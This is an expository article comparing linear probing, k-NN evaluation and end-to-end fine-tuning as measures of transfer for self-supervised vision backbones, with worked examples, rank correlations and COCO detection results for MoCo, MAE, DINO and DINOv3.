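# Linear Probing and End-to-End Fine-Tuning as Measures of Transfer in Self-Supervised Vision Models

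## The evaluation protocols and what each keeps fixed

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task whose answers come from the data themselves, such as filling in a missing part of a photograph. In computer vision, researchers usually do this to get a network they can reuse where labels are scarce, to classify images, find objects or estimate depth. The two most common ways to score such networks are linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on the network's output and keeps the network fixed, and end-to-end fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network on the labelled task. The two methods often rank the same networks differently.

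The backbone, or encoder, is the reusable network f, which maps an image x to a list of numbers f(x), the image's features. A "pretrained representation" is this mapping as it stands at the end of pretraining. A head is a small trainable part that takes the backbone's features and produces a task's output, such as a score for each of 1,000 classes.

Many recent backbones are vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector called a patch token. Patches are often 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 of them. Most ViTs add a class token, a vector that belongs to no patch and can gather information about the whole image. A stack of blocks then updates all these vectors, and within each block an operation called attention gives every vector a weighted mix of the others. The mid-sized ViT-B has 12 blocks and vectors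 of 768 numbers; ViT-L has 24 blocks and vectors of 1,024. The usual dataset for both pretraining and scoring is ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Unless stated otherwise, accuracy means top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's first choice is correct.

### Two ways to pretrain without labels

Contrastive pretraining teaches a network to give similar features to different views of one image. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a well-known version, SimCLR. It takes a batch of N images and distorts each one twice at random, by cropping, changing the colours and blurring, which gives 2N views. The backbone turns every view into features, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the features into a vector z. For two views i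 and j of the same image the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors and the temperature τ controls how strongly the closest wrong matches count. The loss falls when the two views of one image move together and when the other 2(N − 1) views in the batch, the negatives, move away. Later members of the family, such as BYOL and DINO, manage without negatives, so "joint-embedding" is the more accurate name for the family as a whole, which also includes MoCo. In DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on other crops of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

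Masked image modelling hides part of an image and trains a network to predict it. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the masked autoencoder (MAE), the version that most later work compares against. MAE removes a random 75% of the patches and runs the backbone on the remaining 49 of 196. A small decoder then takes the resulting tokens, along with placeholders for the missing patches, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the missing patches. After pretraining, MAE discards the decoder and runs the backbone on whole images. Other masked image modelling methods include BEiT, which predicts a discrete code for each hidden patch instead of its pixels, iBOT, which combines masked prediction with a DINO-style objective, and SimMIM.

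Joint-embedding methods for ViTs typically apply their loss to the class token and ignore the patch tokens, while masked image modelling usually applies its loss to the patches. *Beyond [cls]* (Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues, 2024) notes that masked image modelling applies no loss to the class token, so a protocol that reads only that token evaluates an output the objective did not train directly.

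### Scores from a frozen backbone

k-NN evaluation takes the least compute of the protocols. A researcher runs the backbone once over a labelled training set and stores the features, then classifies each new image by a vote among the labels of the k stored features nearest to its own. Caron and colleagues found that 20 neighbours worked best for most of their models; *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) uses 10, with cosine similarity on the class token. The backbone stays fixed and there is no head to train, so the score measures whether images of one class already lie close together in feature space. The score also depends on how distance is measured. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, note that a model's feature dimensions may differ in scale, in which case a dimension with a large range dominates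 the distance unless the features are normalised first.

Linear probing trains one linear classifier on the frozen features. With labelled images (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), a classification loss ℓ and a pretrained backbone f₀, it solves

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(W f_0(x_i) + b,\ y_i\big)$$

Linear probing changes only the weight matrix W and the offset b. The score therefore measures linear separability, meaning how much class information a weighted sum of the existing features can recover.

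Two papers can both report "linear probing accuracy" for the same backbone and measure somewhat different things, because the probe's setup varies. He and colleagues put a normalising layer between backbone and classifier, which subtracts each feature's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ. The probe is still linear, since W((z − μ)/σ) + b is the same function as W′z + b′, with W′ = W/σ (column by column) and b′ = b − W′μ. The choice of input vector leaves more room for variation. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) uses the class token by default and the average of the patch tokens for one model variant. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) includes a protocol that trains 24 heads on each frozen backbone and keeps the best. The 24 cover every combination of two inputs (the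 averaged last layer, or the last four layers joined together), two head designs, three learning rates and two strengths of weight decay.

A backbone can score low on linear probing even when its features fully determine the class. Suppose it gives each image only two features, and the pair is always (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1). Let the class be the sign of the product, so that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are positive and the other two are negative. No linear rule w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b classifies all four pairs correctly. It would have to be above zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and adding those two conditions gives 2b > 0. It would also have to be below zero at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and adding those gives 2b < 0. A linear rule can get at most three of the four right, as x₁ + x₂ − 1 does, misclassifying only (−1, −1).

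Without changing the backbone, we can put a hidden layer of two units before the classifier, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂). The sum h₁ + h₂ is 2 when the two features agree and 0 when they differ, so the sign of h₁ + h₂ − 1 classifies all four points correctly. The k-NN score would also be perfect if many images sat at each corner, because an image's nearest neighbours would then share its corner and its class.

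Information can also escape a linear probe because it sits in the wrong vectors. If the useful evidence lies in a dozen patch tokens that cover the object, then a class token that never collected it will serve poorly, and an average over all 196 patches will dilute it with background. Attentive probing deals with this case. The backbone stays frozen, but the head now includes a small attention module that weights the patch tokens before the linear classifier. In its simplest form the module learns a single query vector q and forms

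$$y = \sum_{i} a_i z_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top z_i)}{\sum_{k} \exp(q^\top z_k)}$$

where zᵢ is the token of patch i. The linear classifier then reads y. For ViT-B this adds fewer than a thousand parameters to a probe that has about 769,000, though other designs use several queries and extra projections and grow much larger. The score measures what a linear classifier can recover once the head may select among patches. Such a head is no longer a linear function of the features, because the weights aᵢ themselves depend on the tokens.

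### Scores from a backbone that changes

End-to-end fine-tuning minimises the same loss, but over the backbone as well:

$$\min_{W,\,b,\,f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(W f(x_i) + b,\ y_i\big), \qquad \text{with training of } f \text{ starting at } f_0$$

End-to-end fine-tuning trains all the weights, including those of the encoder f. In principle, it always does at least as well as linear probing on the training images, because it could leave f at f₀, but this isn't guaranteed on new images. In the four-point example, fine-tuning could move the points until one of the two features equals the product of the original two, so that a linear rule suffices.

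For ViT-L on ImageNet, the linear head has about 1 million trainable parameters (1,024 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 biases), while fine-tuning adjusts 304 million. The probe therefore has less than one trainable parameter per training image and fine-tuning has roughly 240, which helps explain why their training recipes differ so much. Kaiming He and colleagues fine-tune with heavy distortion and blending of the training images and other guards against overfitting. They switch most of these off for the linear probe because they found them generally harmful there. Both scores also vary considerably with settings such as the learning rate, which is one reason Caron and colleagues gave for reporting k-NN accuracy beside them.

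In the fine-tuning formula, the pretrained backbone f₀ is only the starting point and does not appear in the quantity that training minimises. A fine-tuned score therefore reflects both the backbone's value as an initialisation and whatever the labelled data can teach that kind of architecture from any start. Comparing the score with that of the same architecture trained from random weights helps to separate the two. Chen and colleagues made this comparison on 12 datasets with a wide convolutional network, and pretraining contributed very different amounts to similar fine-tuned scores on two of them. On Stanford Cars, a set of car models, the pretrained network scored 60.0 under linear probing and 92.1 after fine-tuning, but training from random weights reached 91.3, so pretraining added only 0.8 points. On Caltech-101, a set of everyday object categories, the pretrained network scored 93.9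 under linear probing and 94.1 after fine-tuning, while training from random weights reached only 72.5, so pretraining added 21.6 points.

Partial fine-tuning trains the head and the last few blocks and freezes the rest. Training 0 blocks is linear probing, and training all 24 blocks of a ViT-L is full fine-tuning. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* reports ImageNet accuracy for its ViT-L of 73.5% with no blocks trained, 81.0% with one, and 84.9% with all 24. A single ViT-L block has about 12.6 million weights, so training even one adds more than ten times the parameters of the linear head. As more blocks are trained, the score depends less on the pretrained features as they are and more on how well the early blocks support retrained later ones.

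Few-label fine-tuning trains all the weights, as end-to-end fine-tuning does, but on only a small part of the labels, usually 1% or 10%. On ImageNet this means about 13 or 128 images per class, too few to easily make up for poor initial weights. Chen and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the classifier's first five choices. With 1% of the labels, a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, reached 75.5% after SimCLR pretraining, against 48.4% for a baseline trained on the labels alone. With 10%, the two reached 87.8% and 80.4%, so the gap shrank from 27 points to 7. More recent work often measures accuracy across the full range of label fractions. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation*, for example, fine-tunes on 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels, with the same subsets for every model.

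### Three things called generalisation

A protocol fixes what trains. It leaves open which images do the testing, and papers use "generalises well" for at least three different results.

The in-domain score is accuracy on held-out images from the dataset used for pretraining, usually ImageNet. A transfer score is accuracy on a new dataset with its own labels, on which the researcher trains a new head or the whole model. iNaturalist, which covers thousands of species, is a common choice. On a shifted test set, the classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs labels sketches, artistic renditions or corrupted images of the same classes without further training.

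He and colleagues report all three senses of transfer for the same pretrained ViT-B, fine-tuned end to end in each case. It scores 83.6% in-domain and 75.4% when fine-tuned again on iNaturalist 2018, and the ImageNet classifier scores 34.5% when applied unchanged to ImageNet-Sketch. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, each score is comparable only with a rival model's score on the same task, and the ranking of two models can differ between the three senses. A ViT-B that He and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet labels has lower in-domain accuracy (82.3%) but does better than the pretrained model on sketches (35.6%), renditions (49.4% against 48.3%) and corrupted images. Among the shifted test sets, the pretrained model leads only on ImageNet-Adversarial, a set of difficult photographs, with 35.9% against 27.2%. With the larger ViT-L and ViT-H, the pretrained model leads on nearly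 everything.

Terminology varies between papers. Marks and colleagues call a score "out-of-domain" if it comes from any of eleven datasets other than ImageNet, some of which contain ImageNet's categories in other visual styles. Because they run k-NN evaluation, linear probing and fine-tuning anew on each dataset, their out-of-domain scores are transfer scores, even where only the style of the images has changed.

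### Comparing two rankings

When two scores disagree about which models are better, a rank correlation puts a number on the disagreement. Spearman's coefficient ignores the scores themselves and compares positions. Rank the n models by one score, rank them again by the other, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

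The coefficient is 1 when both scores give the same order, −1 when they give reverse orders, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Five ViT-B models, all pretrained on ImageNet-1K without labels, serve as a small example. Their ImageNet accuracies, in per cent, come from *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), a study of probing methods. BEiTv2 is a successor to BEiT.

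| Model | Linear probing | Rank | Fine-tuning | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2 | 79.0 | 1 | 85.0 | 1 | 0 |
| iBOT | 78.7 | 2 | 84.0 | 2 | 0 |
| DINO | 77.3 | 3 | 82.8 | 5 | 4 |
| MAE | 67.7 | 4 | 83.6 | 4 | 0 |
| SimMIM | 51.5 | 5 | 83.8 | 3 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The rankings differ only because DINO and SimMIM swap places. SimMIM trails DINO by almost 26 points under the linear probe and beats it by one point after fine-tuning.

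The coefficient of 0.6 is limited evidence that the two scores agree. With only five models, 21 of the 120 possible orderings give a coefficient of 0.6 or more, so two unrelated scores would agree this well about one time in six. Marks and colleagues compute their coefficient over 26 models. The fine-tuned scores also span only 2.2 points, compared with 27.5 for the linear scores, so a small change in a fine-tuned score can reorder the models.

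Such changes are likely, because the fine-tuning figures come from each model's original paper, and those papers used different recipes, while the linear figures all come from one set-up. DINO's 82.8 is Caron and colleagues' own result. The fine-tuning comparison in *iBOT* (2021) lists 83.6 for the same type of model, a DINO ViT-B, which would tie it with MAE and raise the coefficient to about 0.67. The linear order looks firmer. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues probed the same five models separately and got 78.9 for BEiTv2, 77.8 for iBOT, 76.6 for DINO, 67.8 for MAE and 51.5 for SimMIM. These values differ from the earlier ones by up to a point, but the order is the same.

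## Object detection after contrastive pretraining

The comparison of five models above uses a task with one answer per image. An object detector must label and draw a box around every object in an image, so its backbone must preserve information about where objects are as well as what they are. In 2019, a contrastive model roughly matched, and sometimes beat, one trained with labels at object detection, even though it trailed by 16 points under a linear probe.

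### How a backbone becomes a detector

Most of the results below come from two labelled image datasets, COCO and Pascal VOC. COCO has about 118,000 training images, with objects from 80 categories and around seven labelled objects per image. Pascal VOC is older and smaller, with 20 categories and about 2.3 objects per image.

Detection benchmarks score a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. This prediction passes an IoU threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.75.

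To get the average precision (AP) for one class, we sort the detector's boxes by confidence and go down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). AP is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Suppose the test images contain two cats, and the detector's three most confident cat boxes are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 until the detector has found half the cats and 2/3 when it has found both, which gives an AP of about 0.83, or 83 on a 100-point scale. The final score is the average over classes. AP50 and AP75 each use a single IoU threshold. Plain "AP" averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher. Mask AP applies the same procedure to pixel outlines.

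Many of these studies use Mask R-CNN, a detector from 2017. Its backbone turns the image into a grid of features. A feature pyramid network (FPN) converts this into several grids, from fine to coarse, so that small and large objects each get a suitable resolution. A region proposal network then scans the grids and proposes boxes that probably contain objects. For each box, the detector passes the features inside it to two heads. One predicts the object's class and corrects the box's edges, and the other predicts its outline. Only the backbone is pretrained. The pyramid, the proposal network and both heads start from random weights, and end-to-end fine-tuning trains everything together.

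A convolutional network such as a ResNet suits a feature pyramid because it shrinks its grid in steps, producing feature maps at several resolutions. A plain ViT produces only one resolution, with one token per patch. In *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2021) attached four small modules at equal intervals along the ViT, which enlarge, keep or shrink the grid to give cells 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. The resulting pyramid added 1.7 points of AP with a ViT-B and 1.3 with a ViT-L. *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (2025) added its own adapter to a much newer backbone for the same reason.

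Attention also requires much more computation on the larger images used for detection. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 patches, against 196 in pretraining. The computation grows with the square of the number of patches, so it rises more than 400-fold. To reduce it, Li and colleagues limited attention to windows of 14 by 14 patches in all but four blocks, which kept global attention. Their ViT-B detector has 116 million parameters, about 30 million more than the backbone.

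### Detectors trained from random weights

A detector can also be trained from scratch, though for years researchers believed that this worked badly. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) traced much of the poor performance to two details of the set-up.

Normalisation is one difficulty in training a detector from random initialisation. ResNets rely on batch normalisation, which rescales features by their mean and variance over the current batch of images. Detection images are so large that only about two fit on each processor, too few to estimate these statistics reliably. A fine-tuned network can keep its pretraining statistics fixed, but a randomly initialised network has none. The team either pooled the statistics across processors (synchronised batch normalisation) or switched to group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the batch.

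The length of training also matters. The usual "1×" schedule on COCO is 90,000 steps, or about 12 epochs (passes through the training set). A pretrained backbone already has detectors for edges and textures, which a randomly initialized one must first learn. The table shows box AP on COCO for a Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, where "pretrained" means pretrained on ImageNet with labels.

| Start | 2× schedule | 3× | 4× | 5× | 6× |
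|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| Pretrained | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |

The pretrained network's 3.5-point lead on the 2× schedule vanished at 6×. The random start trained longer on detection, but the pretrained network had already made 100 passes over ImageNet. Including pretraining, the random start on the 6× schedule saw far fewer images than the pretrained network on 2×, but about the same number of pixels, roughly 9 trillion, because detection images are larger. At the strict AP75 threshold, the random start finished about a point ahead. He, Girshick and Dollár suspected that pretraining on classification offers little help with location.

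Detectors trained from random initialization no longer matched pretrained ones when the COCO training set was cut from 10,000 to 3,500 images. With 10,000 images they scored 25.9, against 26.0 for the pretrained detectors. With 3,500 they scored 9.3 against 16.0, and with 1,000 they scored 3.5 against 9.9. A separate search for good settings raised the 3.5 to 5.4. They also fell short on Pascal VOC, scoring 77.6 against 82.7.

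A short training schedule on COCO largely measures how quickly an initialization leads to a good detector, while a long one measures how good the detector eventually gets. Training on a small dataset also tests how well the pretrained weights guard against overfitting. Published detection scores reflect these three properties to different degrees, and He, Girshick and Dollár warned that evaluations of self-supervised features in particular needed more care.

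### MoCo against a supervised ResNet-50

MoCo uses nearly the same contrastive loss as SimCLR, but it draws its negatives from a queue of up to 65,536 feature vectors stored from recent batches, so the batch can stay small. A second encoder computes the stored vectors. Its weights are a running average of the first encoder's, as in DINO's teacher, which keeps the vectors comparable. He, Fan and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 this way on ImageNet without labels in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*. A linear probe on it reached 60.6% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the supervised ResNet-50, as reported by Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020) in *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*.

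Fine-tuned as detectors, the two were much closer. All figures are AP.

| Dataset | Detector and schedule | Random weights | Supervised | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | C4 | 33.8 | 53.5 | 55.9 |
| VOC | dilated C5 | 37.9 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| COCO | FPN, 1× | 31.0 | 38.9 | 38.5 |
| COCO | FPN, 2× | 36.7 | 40.6 | 40.8 |
| COCO | C4, 1× | 26.4 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| COCO | C4, 2× | 35.6 | 40.0 | 40.7 |

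The COCO results are nearly tied, with MoCo ahead by at most 0.7 points and behind once. Its lead on VOC is larger and comes almost entirely from the strict overlap thresholds. With the C4 detector, MoCo gains 0.2 points at AP50 and 3.8 at AP75, so it finds about as many objects but draws tighter boxes. With fine-tuning on only the 5,000 or so VOC images from 2007, the lead at AP75 grew to 7.4 points. MoCo also gained on dense pose estimation, which maps pixels to points on the human body, but trailed by at least 0.8 points on VOC semantic segmentation.

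MoCo's lead depends on the detector and is larger with the C4 design than with dilated C5. C4 takes features from the ResNet's fourth stage and uses the fifth stage as the box head, so the head is part of the original network. Dilated C5 uses two new layers as the head instead. This may partly explain the difference, though He, Fan and colleagues noted only that earlier work had overlooked the detector's role.

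He, Fan and colleagues gave MoCo the same schedule and learning rates as the supervised model, although researchers had chosen those settings for supervised pretraining. MoCo's linear probe worked best with a learning rate of 30, an unusually high value, which suggested that its features differ greatly in scale from supervised ones. To compensate, they kept batch normalisation trainable during fine-tuning for both models. On LVIS, a segmentation benchmark with about 1,000 categories, MoCo then scored 24.1 in mask AP against 23.2 for the supervised model. Freezing the supervised model's normalisation, as was customary, raised its score to 24.4, above MoCo's. They reported the comparison against this stronger baseline.

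Chen, Fan and colleagues then improved MoCo with two ideas from SimCLR and measured how each affected linear accuracy and VOC detection. A deeper projection head alone raised linear accuracy from 60.6% to 66.2% and VOC AP from 55.9 to 56.4. Extra blurring of the training images alone raised linear accuracy less, to 63.4%, but AP more, to 56.8. They concluded that linear accuracy is "not monotonically related" to detection performance.

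That conclusion is true of their table, but the size of the disagreement depends on which models we include. Among their six MoCo variants, the rank correlation between linear accuracy and AP is 0.89. Adding the supervised ResNet-50, which has the best linear accuracy and the worst AP, lowers it to 0.18. In this small sample, linear accuracy predicted AP fairly well within one family of training methods but poorly between families.

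### SimSiam and the effect of the pretraining recipe

SimSiam is a simpler relative of these methods that uses neither negatives nor a running-average encoder. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He reimplemented the main competing methods, pretrained every method for 200 epochs on ImageNet, and searched separately for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. They used C4 detectors, with a 1× schedule for COCO.

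| Method | Linear accuracy | VOC AP | COCO AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 68.3 | 55.5 | 37.9 |
| MoCo v2 | 69.9 | 57.0 | 39.2 |
| BYOL | 70.6 | 55.3 | 37.9 |
| SwAV | 69.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |
| SimSiam | 70.0 | 56.4 | 37.9 |
| SimSiam, second recipe | similar | 57.0 | 39.2 |

BYOL has the best linear accuracy of the five methods and the lowest VOC detection score. Its lead in linear accuracy grows with longer pretraining (at 800 epochs it reaches 74.3%, against 71.3% for SimSiam), but the detection tests used only the 200-epoch models.

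For the last row, Chen and He changed only SimSiam's learning rate and weight decay during pretraining. ImageNet accuracy stayed about the same, but COCO AP rose by 1.3 points, nearly as much as the 1.6-point spread between the five methods. A researcher who tuned the recipe by linear probing would have had no reason to prefer the new settings. The other methods did not get a similar search for a recipe that transfers well, so the table doesn't show which method makes the best detector.

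### Vision transformers on COCO

Li and colleagues ran the corresponding comparison for ViTs and included a baseline properly trained from random initialization. MoCo v3 is the ViT version of the contrastive method. The figures are box AP on COCO with a Mask R-CNN.

| Start | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet labels | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| Random weights | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.9 | 49.3 |
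| BEiT | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| MAE | 50.3 | 53.3 |

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* reports the same numbers but omits the row for random initialization, so readers can see that MoCo v3 matches supervised pretraining but not that both do worse than no pretraining, by 1.0 point of box AP for ViT-B and 1.4 for ViT-L. Only the masked models beat random initialization, and their margin is larger for ViT-L. The pattern is nearly the same for mask AP. MoCo v3 nonetheless has higher linear accuracy on ImageNet than the masked models, a reversal discussed in the next section.

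In the 2019 results, detectors trained from random weights trailed those pretrained with MoCo by several points. The main change is that Li and colleagues trained the random-weight detectors longer and with stronger augmentation, rescaling each image by a factor between 0.1 and 2. They allowed up to 400 epochs from random weights and up to 100 from pretrained ones, and reported each at its best training length. Pretraining of any kind still cut training time by a factor of about four.

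They tried to tune each initialisation equally. For each one they searched at least nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay on ViT-B, then four rates of drop path, a regulariser that randomly skips parts of the network during training. With a pretrained backbone, this takes at least 425 epochs of COCO training before the final runs. Random initialisation needs about three times as many because its trial runs must be longer. The search made some difference, since random initialisation worked best with twice the weight decay of the others, and both it and MoCo v3 worked best with twice the learning rate of the rest. The full search took too much compute for ViT-L, so they reused the ViT-B learning rate and weight decay, which may not be optimal for the larger model. They also tuned on the same images they reported results on, arguing that tuning only three settings leaves little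 room to overfit.

Other differences are harder to remove. MoCo v3 pretrained for 300 epochs, BEiT for 800 and MAE for 1,600, and BEiT depends on a separately trained component that used some 250 million other images. Longer pretraining contributes to MAE's lead over MoCo v3 but seems unlikely to explain all of it, since MAE's detection score rose steeply between 100 and 800 epochs but by only 0.2 after that.

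The best evidence on why the masked models do better comes from an error analysis by Li and colleagues, who calculated how much AP each detector would recover if an oracle fixed one type of error. Detectors from all five initializations classified correctly placed boxes about equally well, but those initialized from masked models placed boxes more accurately and, above all, missed fewer objects. An ImageNet probe measures only classification, on which the five hardly differ according to this analysis.

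Fine-tuned detection is still used, and joint-embedding models don't always do poorly on it. In *CODI* (2026), ViT-S backbones fine-tuned on COCO score 46.2 after supervised pretraining, 48.4 after DINO, 49.4 after iBOT, 49.9 after DINOv2 and 50.4 after the paper's own method. The comparison doesn't include a randomly initialized backbone, and the DINOv2 and *CODI* models use smaller patches, so they also process the image in more detail.

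### A large decoder on a frozen backbone

The newest way to score a backbone on detection is to freeze it and train a much larger head, usually called a decoder, on its features. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a self-supervised ViT with seven billion parameters and a detector with 100 million parameters trained on the ViT's frozen features.

That detector belongs to the DETR family, which has no separate proposal stage. A transformer processes the backbone's tokens. A fixed set of learned vectors, called queries, then gathers information from those tokens, and each query outputs either a class and a box or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one query. The compact DETR-style baseline in *CORDS* (2026) applies the usual losses to these pairs, one each for class, distance between box coordinates and box overlap.

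DINOv3 trained this decoder for 23 epochs on Objects365, a larger detection dataset, and then for 12 epochs on COCO, with images up to 2,048 pixels wide. The best earlier systems fine-tuned their backbones. The last column gives AP when the detector runs at several image sizes and combines the results.

| Backbone | Size of backbone | Trained parameters | COCO AP | AP, several sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
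| EVA-02, fine-tuned | 300 million | 300 million | 65.4 | 65.9 |
| InternImage-G, fine-tuned | 6 billion | 6 billion | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| PEspatial, fine-tuned | 1.9 billion | 2 billion | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| DINOv3, frozen | 7 billion | 100 million | 65.6 | 66.1 |

The frozen backbone's lead is wider on COCO-O, which shows the same classes under six kinds of image shift. It scores 66.4, against 64.0 for the best fine-tuned model with a reported score. Freezing the backbone is also practical because several tasks can share one forward pass through it.

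The COCO result is weaker evidence about freezing than it looks. DINOv3 beats EVA-02 by 0.2 points with a backbone 23 times larger. The table has no fine-tuned DINOv3, so we can't tell how much freezing reduced accuracy. *DINOv3* calls the decoder lightweight, which is fair relative to the seven-billion-parameter backbone, but the decoder is bigger than an entire ViT-B. Li and colleagues trained a whole detector of about that size from random weights and reached 48.9.

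How does this test relate to linear probing and fine-tuning? Write L for the training loss, f₀ for the pretrained backbone and h for the head. If the decoder is flexible enough to imitate any linear head, then

$$\min_{h \in \text{decoders},\, f} L(h \circ f)\ \le\ \min_{h \in \text{decoders}} L(h \circ f_0)\ \le\ \min_{h \in \text{linear}} L(h \circ f_0)$$

The right-hand gap is what the decoder gains by combining features in ways a weighted sum can't, as the hidden layer did in the four-point example. A decoder can also compare tokens across the image, which a detector needs to tell two adjacent dogs from one. The left-hand gap is what fine-tuning gains by changing the features. If f₀ gives two different images identical features, any head gives them identical outputs, but fine-tuning can make the features differ. A strong decoder on a frozen backbone therefore measures roughly what information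 the decoder can learn to use from the features. The inequalities concern training loss. They may not hold on new images, because a large decoder can overfit where a linear head would not.

A heavier decoder also affects the detection score. *DINOv3* acknowledges that lightweight probes remove confounding factors, but does not use them in its detection experiment because they can't show a backbone's full potential in a larger system. Its comparison changes the backbone, decoder and training recipe at once.

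Several groups have since frozen other backbones, with less encouraging results in at least one case. *SIGMA* (2026), in a discussion that covers DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and others, reports that foundation models often do worse at detection when the backbone stays frozen. A smaller decoder makes the score depend more on the features. For 3D detection, *SOCO* (2026) uses a light trainable module to build a feature pyramid from tokens at four depths of a frozen backbone.

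The cleanest design uses the same decoder for every backbone. *WALDO* (2026), a study of finding one particular object in a cluttered scene from an example picture, trains the same decoder on six frozen backbones with the same loss, optimiser, data split and random seed, and matches the number of tokens per image. But the backbones range from ViT-B to ViT-L, so the results rank the models as released and can't show which training objective was better.

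## Masked autoencoders and MoCo v3: opposite rankings on ImageNet

MAE outperformed MoCo v3 on COCO object detection, but their ranking on ImageNet depends on the evaluation protocol. For a ViT-L under a linear probe, Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, reported 77.6% accuracy with MoCo v3, while He and colleagues reported 75.8% with MAE. After end-to-end fine-tuning, MAE leads by the same 1.8 points, with 85.9% against 84.1% for MoCo v3.

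### How MAE trains a backbone

MAE first turns each of an image's 196 patches into a vector with a linear layer and adds a positional embedding, a fixed pattern of numbers that marks the patch's position. It then shuffles the vectors and gives the encoder only the first 49. This selects the visible patches uniformly at random and takes little compute.

The placeholders that the decoder receives are 147 copies of a mask token, a single learned vector that stands for "missing patch". MAE reverses the shuffle to put every token back in its place and adds positional embeddings again. Without them the 147 copies would be identical, and the decoder would have no way to tell a missing patch of sky from a missing patch of grass. Eight narrow transformer blocks process the set, and a last linear layer outputs 768 numbers per patch, the red, green and blue values of 16 × 16 pixels. With M the set of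 hidden patches, x the true pixels and x̂ the predicted ones, the squared-error loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \frac{1}{768}\,\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

Kaiming He and colleagues also tried normalising each target patch by its own mean and standard deviation, which sharpens local contrast. This worked slightly better, and they used it for their best models.

Masked autoencoders hide most of the image because neighbouring patches resemble each other. If only a few patches were missing, a network could fill them in by extending the surrounding lines and textures, without learning much about objects.

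For evaluation, they trained the linear probe for 90 epochs and fine-tuned ViT-L for 50. During fine-tuning, each block's learning rate is 0.75 times that of the block above it, so the first of the 24 blocks trains at about a thousandth of the head's rate (0.75²⁴ ≈ 0.001). The late blocks can therefore change far more than the early ones.

### Design choices that move one score and not the other

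He et al. varied MAE's design one choice at a time, pretraining a ViT-L for 800 epochs in each case, and evaluated each variant by both linear probing and end-to-end fine-tuning. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Change from the default | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| Decoder of 1 block instead of 8 | 65.5 | 84.8 |
| Decoder of 12 blocks | 73.3 | 84.4 |
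| Decoder vectors of 128 numbers instead of 512 | 69.1 | 84.9 |
| Mask tokens in the encoder too | 59.6 | 84.2 |
| Normalised pixels as the target | 73.9 | 85.4 |
| Discrete codes as the target, as in BEiT | 71.6 | 85.3 |
| No random cropping or flipping | 65.7 | 84.0 |
| 75% hidden in large blocks, not at random | 63.9 | 82.8 |

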